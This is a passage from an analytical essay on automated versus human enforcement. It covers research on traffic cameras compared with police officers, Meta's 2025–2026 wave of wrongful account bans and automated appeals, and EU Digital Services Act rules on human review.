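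Wells points out that the drivers' preference for officers depended on an assumption that an officer would assess the danger and charge only those who posed a serious risk. Drivers who think they drive well can expect such an officer to let them off. So the drivers were comparing a camera that had caught them, or might, with an imaginary officer who would probably have been lenient.

Resentment of speed cameras can also damage people's opinion of the police. In a 2008 blog post, *Hands up who's a better than average driver?*, Wells reported that the president of the Police Superintendents' Association considered the cameras one cause of the public's declining confidence in the police. Drivers apparently saw the cameras as a police tool, much as forum members may see AutoModerator as the volunteer moderators' tool.

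*Individualism and identity* (Wells and Wills, 2009) argues that drivers resist speed cameras because the system's view of them clashes with their own. People who think of themselves as normal and respectable feel it is unjust to receive a notice that treats them as risky, deviant and even criminal. This account weakens the explanation that drivers resent cameras for being impersonal. A driver can feel insulted without believing that the camera has an opinion of them, because the fine itself puts them in a category they reject. An officer might soften the insult by treating the driver as a decent person who made a mistake.

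### Phone cameras and the officers who do the same job

Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Camera or cop*, compared police officers with a newer kind of camera that catches drivers using a phone. The camera photographs every driver who passes. Software picks out the images that seem to show phone use, the system deletes the rest, and a person checks the selected images before anyone receives a fine. The enforcement is therefore only partly automated, but the driver never meets the person who checks the images. In 2022, Australian drivers received 312,945 fines for phone use from cameras and 49,397 from police officers.

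The researchers interviewed 26 Queensland police officers by telephone. The officers said they gave drivers a chance to explain, mainly in case there was an emergency. One driver claimed that his mother-in-law had just died. When the officer asked for her name and the hospital, the driver gave up and asked for the ticket.

But hearing the driver out seldom changed the result. Several officers said they always issued a fine, because Queensland police class phone use as a life-or-death offence for which drivers should not get a warning. Others used some discretion, for instance when a driver was looking at a map in a traffic jam. The relational model suggests that being heard could still matter, and one officer said drivers usually went away apologising. But these are officers' accounts of their own conduct, which they had reasons to describe favourably.

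The officers doubted that cameras could be as fair as police. A camera gives drivers no chance to explain an emergency, and some officers thought it might mistake another object for a phone. Truelove and colleagues know of no research comparing the accuracy of cameras and officers. Some officers also worried that drivers would see the cameras as a way to raise revenue.

The researchers then surveyed 292 Australian drivers, mostly women, recruited through social media and universities. Each driver imagined receiving a fine for phone use from an officer and another from a camera, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely various kinds of treatment were in each case. The table gives the effect size, which is the average gap between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

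| What drivers rated | Higher for | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Officer | 0.34 |
| Politeness | Officer | 0.32 |
| Listening | Officer | 0.30 |
| Confidence in the decision | Officer | 0.30 |
| Fairness | Officer | 0.22 |
| Voice (a chance to give their views) | Neither | About 0 |
| Trustworthy motives | Neither | About 0 |

Drivers rated officers slightly higher on five of the seven questions. Fairness ratings averaged 4.12 for the officer and 3.87 for the camera, so drivers expected both to be fair. The gap is about 6% of the scale, close to the 4% gap between software and paid contractors in Pan and colleagues' experiment on content moderation. Confidence that the decision would be right averaged 3.92 for the officer and 3.63 for the camera.

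The lack of a difference on voice is surprising, because the police officers and Wells's drivers thought cameras gave drivers no voice. Truelove and colleagues suggest that many drivers don't know they can explain themselves to an officer. Drivers may also think they can object to either kind of fine, but that only an officer would listen.

Only six of the 292 drivers had received a fine from an officer for using a phone, and only three from a camera. The rest were imagining the experience, like most participants in the moderation experiments. The drivers also rated both enforcers, which probably sharpened the contrast, as it did in Raveendhran and Fast's experiments. Some of the questions, such as how polite the enforcer would be, are also hard to answer about a camera.

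### Who benefits from an officer's discretion

Drivers who expect an officer to treat them worse than others have a reason to prefer cameras. In Bates, Anderson and McLean's *Exploring Young Drivers' Perceptions of Procedurally Just Policing*, young Australian drivers said that police had been respectful, had let them give their side and could be trusted, but had not been neutral. They felt that officers picked them out for being male, the type of car they drove or the plate that new drivers must display. Wells's drivers complained that cameras treated them the same as everyone else.

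Neutrality may also matter for young drivers' behaviour. Bates, Allen and Watson (2016), in *The influence of the elements of procedural justice and speed camera enforcement*, surveyed 237 young novice drivers in Queensland about mobile speed cameras and point-to-point cameras, which calculate a vehicle's average speed between two places. For both types, drivers who thought the enforcement was more neutral reported less speeding. Voice, respect and trustworthy motives did not predict speeding for either type.

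This result suggests that cameras need not imitate officers to be effective, because they already provide the part of procedural justice that seems to matter. But the study is small and relies on self-reports, and drivers who seldom speed may see cameras as neutral because they have never had a fine to resent. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios later surveyed a much larger group of drivers of all ages and did not find that the fairness of camera procedures predicted speeding. *Does procedural justice predict intentions to speed?* links fairer treatment at police stops to lower intentions to speed among 2,124 young drivers in Queensland and Victoria, so fairness from officers may matter too.

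The strongest evidence that discretion can be harmful comes from Chicago. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, compared the people driving on Chicago's roads with those who received camera tickets and those whom police stopped. One of the researchers gives examples in an article about the study. According to Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, on roads where half the drivers are Black, Black drivers receive about 54% of camera tickets but make up about 70% of police stops. Dividing each share by the remainder gives the rate for a Black driver relative to other drivers:

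$$\text{cameras: } \frac{0.54}{0.46} \approx 1.2 \qquad \text{police: } \frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 2.3$$

On such a road, a Black driver is about 1.2 times as likely as a non-Black driver to get a camera ticket and 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police.

Levinson concludes that cameras have no racial bias, which goes a little further than the study's findings. Xu and colleagues found that Black drivers were more likely to get camera tickets whatever the share of white drivers on the road, although camera tickets matched the racial mix of drivers better than police stops did. Cameras cannot recognise race, but people choose where to put them. If a city put most of its cameras in Black neighbourhoods, Black drivers would pay more fines even though each camera treated everyone alike.

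Cameras also enforce speed limits without an encounter between driver and officer. Levinson notes that traffic stops can escalate quickly and sometimes fatally, and that Chicago police made more than 570,000 of them in 2023, up from fewer than 200,000 in 2016. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), a study of New York City, describes cities turning to cameras to make roads safer without expanding contact with the police. For someone who is afraid of being pulled over, avoiding that contact is the main benefit. Automating online moderation has no closely equivalent benefit, because a rude volunteer moderator cannot physically harm a user. But speed cameras would replace only some stops, since over half of Chicago's in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment.

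This argument can win public support. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* (Ralph, Barajas and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a representative sample of American adults, which had 1,468 respondents according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases*. Some read a short description of how a camera programme works, and others read that its purpose was to reduce racial bias and contact with the police. Support was 57% in the first group and 71% in the second.

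Ralph and colleagues give an imprecise estimate, an odds ratio of 1.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.18. If support is 57% without the racial justice message, that interval corresponds to support of roughly 60% to 81% with it. The message did not cause a backlash among white people, conservatives or people who approve of racial profiling, though it had no effect on some groups.

The respondents were judging a policy, and someone who votes for cameras may still resent a fine. Ralph thinks it will be easier to win support than to keep it, and blames earlier bribery scandals in cities such as Chicago for damaging the cameras' reputation. She recommends choosing camera locations only from crash statistics and spending the revenue on road safety. Both would make it easier for drivers to believe that the authority means well, because a camera's neutrality alone does not prove this.

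### Officers who follow a script

If officers' advantage is that they can be polite and listen, training them to do so more consistently should improve drivers' opinions of the police. Researchers tested this in two trials and got very different results.

In *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues compared two ways of conducting roadside breath tests in Queensland. Some officers carried out the test as usual, which took about 20 seconds and involved little conversation. Others followed a script in which they explained how many people died in crashes, said that the police wanted to reduce the number, and asked drivers for their views on police priorities. Drivers who heard the script saw the police as more legitimate, fair and respectful.

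MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat this in Scotland during a Christmas road safety campaign. They paired the country's 20 road policing units and randomly assigned one unit in each pair to the new approach. Officers in those units received a card of key messages to work into each stop in their own words, and gave drivers a leaflet. All the units handed out questionnaires before and after the new approach began.

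The researchers compared how opinions changed in the two groups of units, using a difference-in-differences estimate:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{new approach}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{usual approach}}$$

The effect was negative for the perceived fairness of the stop and satisfaction with it. Drivers' opinions improved over the period in the units that carried on as usual, but not in the units that used the messages. General trust in the police and their perceived legitimacy did not change significantly.

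The evidence that the approach backfired is fairly weak. The two negative effects were significant only at the 10% level, and drivers returned 816 of 12,431 questionnaires (6.6%). The estimates for all seven outcomes were negative, but the outcomes are closely related, so this pattern is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The trial provides better evidence that the messages did not help than that they did harm.

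MacQueen and Bradford offer several possible reasons. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to put drivers at ease, and at least 80% of drivers gave positive answers to every question about the stop, so there was little room for improvement. The messages may have made stops longer, which irritates people. Officers may also have recited the card, making the conversation feel scripted and bureaucratic. If so, the trial made officers more like an automated notice, giving the right information without showing attention to the driver.

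The two results are consistent if fair treatment helps most where people get very little of it. Standard breath tests in Queensland were abrupt, while Scottish stops already involved conversation. A camera fine sent by post is more like those breath tests. But police let most drivers in both trials go without a penalty, so the trials measured reactions to being checked, which may differ from reactions to being punished.

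### A letter with the camera fine

Another Queensland trial, reported by Bates, Bennett and colleagues in *Queensland Speeding Engagement Trial*, involved drivers who had all been fined after a camera caught them speeding. It tested whether adding a letter based on procedural justice, or fair treatment, to the fine would improve drivers' opinion of the police and reduce their later speeding. In 2017, the researchers assigned batches of fines at random. Of the 16,155 drivers in the final analysis, 8,209 received the letter and 7,946 received only the usual notice.

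The letter gave the number of people killed and injured by speeding in Queensland and explained that the authorities set speed limits to reduce serious crashes. It also said that money from fines paid for road improvements, safety education and blood products for hospitals. The researchers meant these statements to convey respect, neutrality and trustworthy motives. The letter could offer drivers little voice because a notice is one-way communication.

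The researchers report that drivers aged 25 and over who had received the letter were 11% less likely to get another speeding fine over the next 12 months than those who had not. Because their model counts offences, the figure is best read as 11% fewer speeding offences rather than 11% fewer people offending. If drivers without the letter had averaged a hypothetical 0.40 offences over the year, the letter would have prevented about four offences for every hundred drivers.

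The letter made no significant difference to speeding among drivers under 25, or to other traffic offences, so the 11% applies to only one age group. The researchers made four comparisons. If the letter had no effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level was almost one in five, assuming the comparisons were independent. The researchers had reason to analyse young drivers separately, since they speed more, but a second trial would make the result much more convincing. The lack of a significant effect on young drivers also does not prove that the letter worked less well for them, particularly if there were fewer of them.

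Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. The study plan included drivers' views of the police, but the published analysis uses only offence records, so it cannot show whether the letter made enforcement seem fairer to drivers. The researchers acknowledge that drivers may have slowed down because they learned more about how speeding causes crashes. They thought it unlikely that the letter worked by making drivers feel watched, because it should then also have reduced other offences and worked on young drivers. But a letter about speeding might make people feel watched only for speeding.

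The lack of any effect on other offences also fits learning better than acceptance of the police's authority, which should have improved compliance with other traffic rules too. However, police probably catch few of the people who ignore a stop sign, so the records might not show a modest improvement.

Like the Facebook experiment with messages after removals, the letter trial leaves open whether perceived fairness caused the improvement. It suggests that a camera fine can work better with a good letter than without one, but it doesn't show whether either works better than an officer's ticket.

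Other letters have had mixed results. In *Enveloping the research evidence*, Savigar-Shaw and Wells review studies of warning letters to drivers. One study linked the letters to fewer collisions but not fewer convictions, and in another, safety materials had no effect on later driving records. They also describe Operation Tutelage, in which British police wrote to the owners of more than 700,000 apparently uninsured vehicles between 2020 and 2023. Nearly 80% reportedly then insured their vehicles, though some would presumably have done so without a letter.

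Savigar-Shaw and Wells recommend that a letter explain how the police identified the offence and why they were looking for it, use a respectful tone, and include contact details so the driver can reply. Contact details would give the driver some voice if somebody answers. The letter should also deal only with the offence in question. British drivers, for instance, may not know that the ban on handheld phones applies while they wait at traffic lights.

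### Respect for the law, views of the camera and fear of being caught

Drivers who dislike cameras might still keep to the speed limit because they agree with it. In *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy*, Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) surveyed 1,168 Australian drivers to see which beliefs went with less speeding. They based their questions on Tankebe's model of legitimacy but counted a felt obligation to obey as part of legitimacy, though Tankebe had wanted to keep the two separate.

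Drivers thought visible cameras were fairer and more effective than hidden ones. Visible cameras averaged 2.78 out of 4 for fair outcomes, compared with 2.50 for hidden ones. The gap in effectiveness was much larger, at 4.50 versus 2.86 out of 7.

However, these opinions did not predict how often people said they speeded. The table shows standardised coefficients from the models for visible cameras. A coefficient of −0.24 means that a driver one standard deviation higher on a belief speeds about a quarter of a standard deviation less. The models for hidden cameras gave much the same results.

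| Belief | Over the limit by 1 km/h or more | Over the limit by 10 km/h or more |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the speeding law is right | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| The speeding law reflects my moral values | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Camera procedures are fair | −0.08, not significant | −0.02, not significant |
| Visible cameras give fair outcomes | 0.07, not significant | 0.01, not significant |
| Visible cameras are effective | −0.05, not significant | −0.04, not significant |

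Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios conclude that authorities should build respect for traffic law in general and rely less on improving attitudes to particular kinds of enforcement. If they are right, drivers who believe in the speed limit would comply about as much whether cameras or officers enforced it.

Their analysis may underestimate the importance of fair cameras. If fair procedures work by building respect for the authority, as Tyler argues, a model that includes respect for the law would show little separate effect of fairness. To test this, researchers would need to follow drivers over time and see whether an unfair fine reduces their respect for the law.

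The belief that it is right to obey the speeding law is also close to the behaviour it predicts. People who speed every day have a reason to say in a survey that there is nothing very wrong with it, so the speeding may shape the belief. Both were measured in the same questionnaire, which may partly explain why the links here are several times stronger than in the Twitter survey, where the researchers had the platform's own records of violations.

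Fear of being caught still matters on the road. About 73% of the drivers admitted to speeding in the past month in places where they thought a camera was unlikely, which suggests they did not feel fully bound by the speed limit. Deterrence theorists argue that a penalty works best when it is certain, severe and quick. Cameras do well on certainty, and young drivers in Bates, Anderson and Rodwell's *A qualitative study of young drivers and deterrence based road policing* said that cameras made being caught seem more certain. An officer's ticket is quicker, because a camera fine comes by post, when the driver may have forgotten the journey. *Speeding and deterrence* (Anderson and Truelove, 2025) directly compares officers and cameras as deterrents.

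The certainty of being caught applies only where there is a camera, and drivers can find out where the cameras are. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios report that 61% of drivers had used technology that shows the locations of traffic cameras, such as Google Maps or Waze. These drivers sped more often than other drivers, even after the researchers adjusted for age and gender, and felt less obliged to obey the speeding law. They had noticed an average of 1.9 hidden cameras in the past two weeks, compared with 1.1 for other drivers. The apps may encourage speeding, but people who already like to speed also have more reason to use them.

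Hidden cameras are meant to solve this problem by leaving drivers unsure where they might be caught. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe a study in which the effect of visible mobile cameras disappeared within 1,500 metres. In New Zealand, speeding, crashes and deaths fell after the authorities replaced visible cameras with hidden ones and put up signs warning that hidden cameras might be operating, and the improvement lasted for the next two years. Hidden cameras, which drivers consider less fair, may therefore deter speeding over a wider area. But the New Zealand trial took place before drivers had warning apps, which could be weakening that advantage.

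## Wrongful account bans and the right to a human review

In 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users lost their accounts, some over accusations of child sexual exploitation, and could not get anyone at Meta to discuss it. Drivers who think a traffic camera has made a mistake can dispute the fine, but these users found no comparable way to correct a mistake by Meta.

### The 2025 ban wave

*Instagram wrongly accuses some users of breaching child sex abuse rules*, a BBC story from July 2025 reprinted by The Announcer GH, reports that more than 100 people had contacted the BBC about wrongful bans. By August, when BBC News published *Angry, confused and worried about police*, the number had passed 500, and tens of thousands of people had complained elsewhere.

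Instagram suspended a 21-year-old Texan, whom the BBC calls Lucia, saying she had broken its policy on child sexual exploitation, but did not tell her which post was at fault. She guessed that the software had misjudged a photograph of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. She appealed, and about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta, Instagram restored her account without explanation. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days over a supposed breach of the cybersecurity rules. According to CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*, a Calgary DJ who expected an answer to his appeal within two days was still waiting after about 130.

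Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem. It repeatedly refused to comment on individual cases, though it often reversed the bans after the BBC asked about them. More than 36,000 people signed a petition accusing Meta of using AI both to ban people unfairly and to reject their appeals. Meta did not comment on the petition, so outsiders cannot be sure that software made every one of these decisions.

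Nobody outside Meta knows how many bans were wrong. The number can't be estimated from complaints to a broadcaster, because people choose whether to complain and some who do may have broken the rules. But Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly accused the owners of more than 6,000 accounts.

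Meta also widened the rule that month. Schneider (2025) notes in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta could now disable an account for liking or saving abuse material, whereas earlier guidelines mentioned only restricting some features. The change came too late to explain the bans the BBC's interviewees received in April, May and June.

### Fewer automatic removals, except for the worst offences

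The ban wave began soon after Meta promised to make fewer mistakes. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company removed too much harmless content and wrongly put too many people in "Facebook jail". Meta would now use software to search for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported them. It would also set a higher confidence threshold for its software to remove content.

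Meta soon reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* shows that Meta was also removing much less content. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. If removals and mistakes both halve, each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. The comparison is rough, since the spam figures are not limited to the United States.

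YouTube loosened its enforcement too. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told reviewers to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter. That October, YouTube began letting some people whose channels it had terminated apply for a new channel after a year.

Meta's change left automatic searches for child sexual exploitation in place. A search for a rare offence can produce many false accusations even if the software is very accurate. If *b* is the share of accounts that are guilty, *r* the share of guilty accounts that the software catches and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags, then

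$$\text{share of bans that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + rb}$$

Suppose a platform has a billion accounts, one in 10,000 of which breaks the rules, and its software bans 90% of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. It will ban 90,000 guilty accounts and almost 100,000 innocent ones, so about 53% of its bans will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low overall error rate should not reassure anyone who has lost an account. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1% of everything people post, which would allow up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. That figure covers content, not accounts.

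The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways Meta bans people. Most violations earn strikes, which expire after a year and lead to a ban only when enough accumulate. An "egregious" violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can end an account at once. Someone wrongly accused of posting such material can therefore lose their account immediately, while someone wrongly accused of spam may only get a warning.

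### Appeals that end in minutes

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely more on AI and less on outside contractors for enforcement, while people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. It also introduced an AI support assistant that typically responds in under five seconds. Meta said most people who gave feedback on the assistant reported a positive experience, but this excludes users who gave no feedback.

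Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, relays a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. A Meta spokesman replied that the company's new tools made fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. Both claims may be true, but they don't explain why the appeals failed to catch the errors.

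SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would accept no further appeal. Only chatbots answered her, and none could help. Although a quick reply is useful when someone is resetting a password, in a ban appeal it is a sign that nobody has read the appeal.

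### What people conclude from an unanswered mistake

People wrongly accused by software know firsthand that it does not always apply the rules as written. If nobody explains the error, they have to explain it themselves, and some blame poor technology while others blame the people who own it.

*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics in Germany accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. A week earlier, Meta had suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, and then apologised. A classifier that misreads political posts could produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. Chance could also appear to produce one, because people remember the bans that match their suspicions. But when a company gives no reasons for its bans, users cannot easily rule out deliberate censorship.

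Onlookers in Bigman and colleagues' experiments blamed a company less when the discrimination came from its algorithm, but the people Meta banned seem to have readily blamed Meta. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues describe platforms as "faceless bureaucracies" whose power over users breeds resentment.

The bans also felt personal, even to people who thought software had imposed them. Lucia, who hopes to work in juvenile justice, found the accusation disgusting. A former London teacher whom the BBC calls Ryan was afraid the police would knock on his door. The impersonality explanation may hold for a missing tag, but an accusation of child sexual exploitation condemns someone whether a person or software makes it, much as a speeding notice offended drivers who thought of themselves as respectable.

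People attribute consistency to software more readily than any other quality, but Meta often restored accounts only after a journalist called, which undermined this further source of legitimacy. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after they were hacked. According to Constantin, she sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. If the hackers posted the material, the software may have identified it correctly even though the ban punished the wrong person.

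Victims of abuse have also needed connections at Meta. In the case the Oversight Board reviewed, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

These reports don't show whether a wrongful ban makes people less willing to follow the rules, and a banned person has no chance to follow them anyway. Some people told the Board that they had opened a new account and that Meta then banned it for evading the first ban. An innocent person trying to return would look like a repeat offender in a platform's records.

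### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform that bans a user to give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The platform must also disclose whether it used automated means to make the decision or to detect the content. The BBC reported that none of the people whose cases it described had learned which post was at fault, including a dress shop owner who lived in the Netherlands, an EU country.

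Article 20 lets users complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Its sixth paragraph requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This rule does not cover the original decision, so software may still ban someone with no human involvement, and the user has a right to human review only after complaining.

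The paragraph also does not specify how much the person must do. A reviewer who reads the appeal, examines the account and can overrule the software would clearly satisfy it. A reviewer who approves the software's recommendation in three seconds might satisfy its wording but would hardly serve its purpose.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for a nominal fee or none. Someone in Hanson's position can seek another review even if Meta's message implies otherwise, and Article 20 requires the platform to tell them about this option. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and their decisions don't bind either side. A shop that sells through Instagram may suffer most of the damage before the decision arrives.

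In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not appear to let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The appeal systems did not seem to let users submit explanations or supporting evidence, EUbusiness reported. Under such a system, a user like Lucia could not tell Meta that the friend in the photograph was 21.

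Meta then offered to change its procedures. The European Commission made the offer legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to comply (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The changes include a text box for appeals and room for up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). The Commission closed this part of its investigation without a final ruling that Meta had broken the law.

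These changes should give people more voice. In Shim and Jhaver's experiment on reporting posts, a text box raised participants' ratings of voice. However, the changes concern what a user can submit, and add nothing to Article 20's requirements on who must read it.

### Do appeals restore legitimacy?

Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on unfavourable moderation decisions by software, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. None of the appeals made participants feel more in control, or see the decision as fairer or the system as more accountable or trustworthy.

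The text of the appeals suggests why. Participants argued the decision was wrong, but many also objected to the platform moderating such content at all, to the use of software and to inconsistent enforcement. An appeal form can address the first complaint, but it does little for someone who thinks software shouldn't have made the decision.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied how 267 people judged loan decisions. Being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. If this carries over to moderation, people may care more about being able to object than about having a human involved, though a sample of that size could miss a modest effect of oversight.

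The conflict might arise because a rejected borrower often has facts that the software lacked, such as a new job, while somebody whose joke a platform removed can mostly repeat that it was a joke. Many wrongful bans resemble the loan cases, because the user knows that hackers had the password or how old a friend is. In the TikTok experiment in Indonesia and Pakistan, the right to contest an algorithm's decision did not help when people disagreed with the decision.

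The participants in these studies were judging procedures, whereas a banned person mainly wants the account back. The Dutch shop owner sent the BBC a tearful message of thanks when Instagram restored hers. Ryan got an apology after two months and was flabbergasted by its tone. Instagram banned him again within hours of the BBC questioning Meta. Reversing an error returns what the person lost, but it confirms that the system can make such errors. Without an explanation, the person has no reason to expect that it won't happen again.

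### What a human reviewer can add

The strongest argument for human review is that it catches mistakes that software repeats. The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments on its case, many from people whose appeals Meta had rejected within moments. It concluded that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the decision through the same automated process again.

A reviewer's independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose that software wrongly bans 1,000 people who all appeal. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer who examines a case properly still upholds the wrong decision, and *d* the share of cases in which the reviewer simply defers to the software:

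$$\text{wrongful bans left} = 1000 \times \left[d + (1-d)q\right]$$

If human reviewers consider 1,000 wrongful bans, never defer to the software, and get one case in five wrong, 200 of the bans remain. If they defer half the time and make errors at the same rate in the other cases, 600 remain. Running the same software again on the same information is equivalent to deferring every time, so all 1,000 remain.

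When the pandemic sent YouTube's moderators home in 2020, the company let software remove more videos without human review. It knew this would cause more mistakes and assigned extra staff to appeals. Removals roughly doubled to more than 11 million in the second quarter. YouTube reversed about half of the removals that people appealed, compared with a quarter before. Very few people appealed, though, so many mistakes were probably never corrected.

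Ryan's case shows that human review can fail. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his account in June 2025 and concluded that he had broken the rules on child sexual exploitation. Weeks later, Instagram apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. The moderator may have trusted the software, had too little time or applied a vague rule.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. The Oversight Board's decision *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) concerned a video of a politician who called for the hanging of public officials. Meta's software flagged it 45 times. One human reviewer found a violation and another found none, so Meta's policy specialists had to settle the matter. A user's appeal could have failed only because it reached the stricter reviewer.

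More detailed instructions make reviewers more consistent, but the Oversight Board warns that overly prescriptive ones lead to "a robotic analysis" that misses context. With too much discretion, two reviewers can reach opposite decisions on the same facts. Users who want a person to consider their circumstances would therefore have to accept some of the inconsistency they complain about elsewhere.

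Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the checking the policies expect. Requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate without improving it. On a platform, the promise that "a person reviewed your appeal" might calm users while changing few decisions. Some users told the Oversight Board that they had paid for Meta Verified, a subscription with access to support agents, and had reached an agent but received no meaningful help.

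The cost of human review is a weaker objection than it first appears. If users appealed 1% of the decisions in the European Commission's six-month database, platforms would face around 209,000 appeals a day. At two minutes each, about 930 people working seven and a half hours a day could handle them, about a quarter of the number of moderators that TikTok alone has for the EU. At twenty minutes each, which is closer to a real hearing, platforms would need about 9,300 people. The 1% is a guess, and companies would also need reviewers in every European language.

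Platforms can spend that time on the people most likely to benefit. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2024) tried this in *AppealMod*, a four-month randomised trial in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Banned users had to answer questions about their case before a volunteer would see the appeal. Many gave up, so moderators saw only 30% of the appeals but granted about as many as in the control group. Few people with a good case therefore seem to have dropped out, although the number of successful appeals doesn't measure how the other users felt about the extra questions. Meta's new text box could do the same if the company used the answers to decide which cases need human review.

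The Oversight Board wants human reviewers to prioritise edge cases, and considers this especially important when a single violation leads to a permanent ban. It also criticised Instagram for having no penalty between a block on live broadcasting and a permanent ban, and suggested making accounts read-only for a set period. A similar freeze while a human reviewer considered an appeal would stop a guilty user from posting and let an innocent one keep their photographs and contacts.
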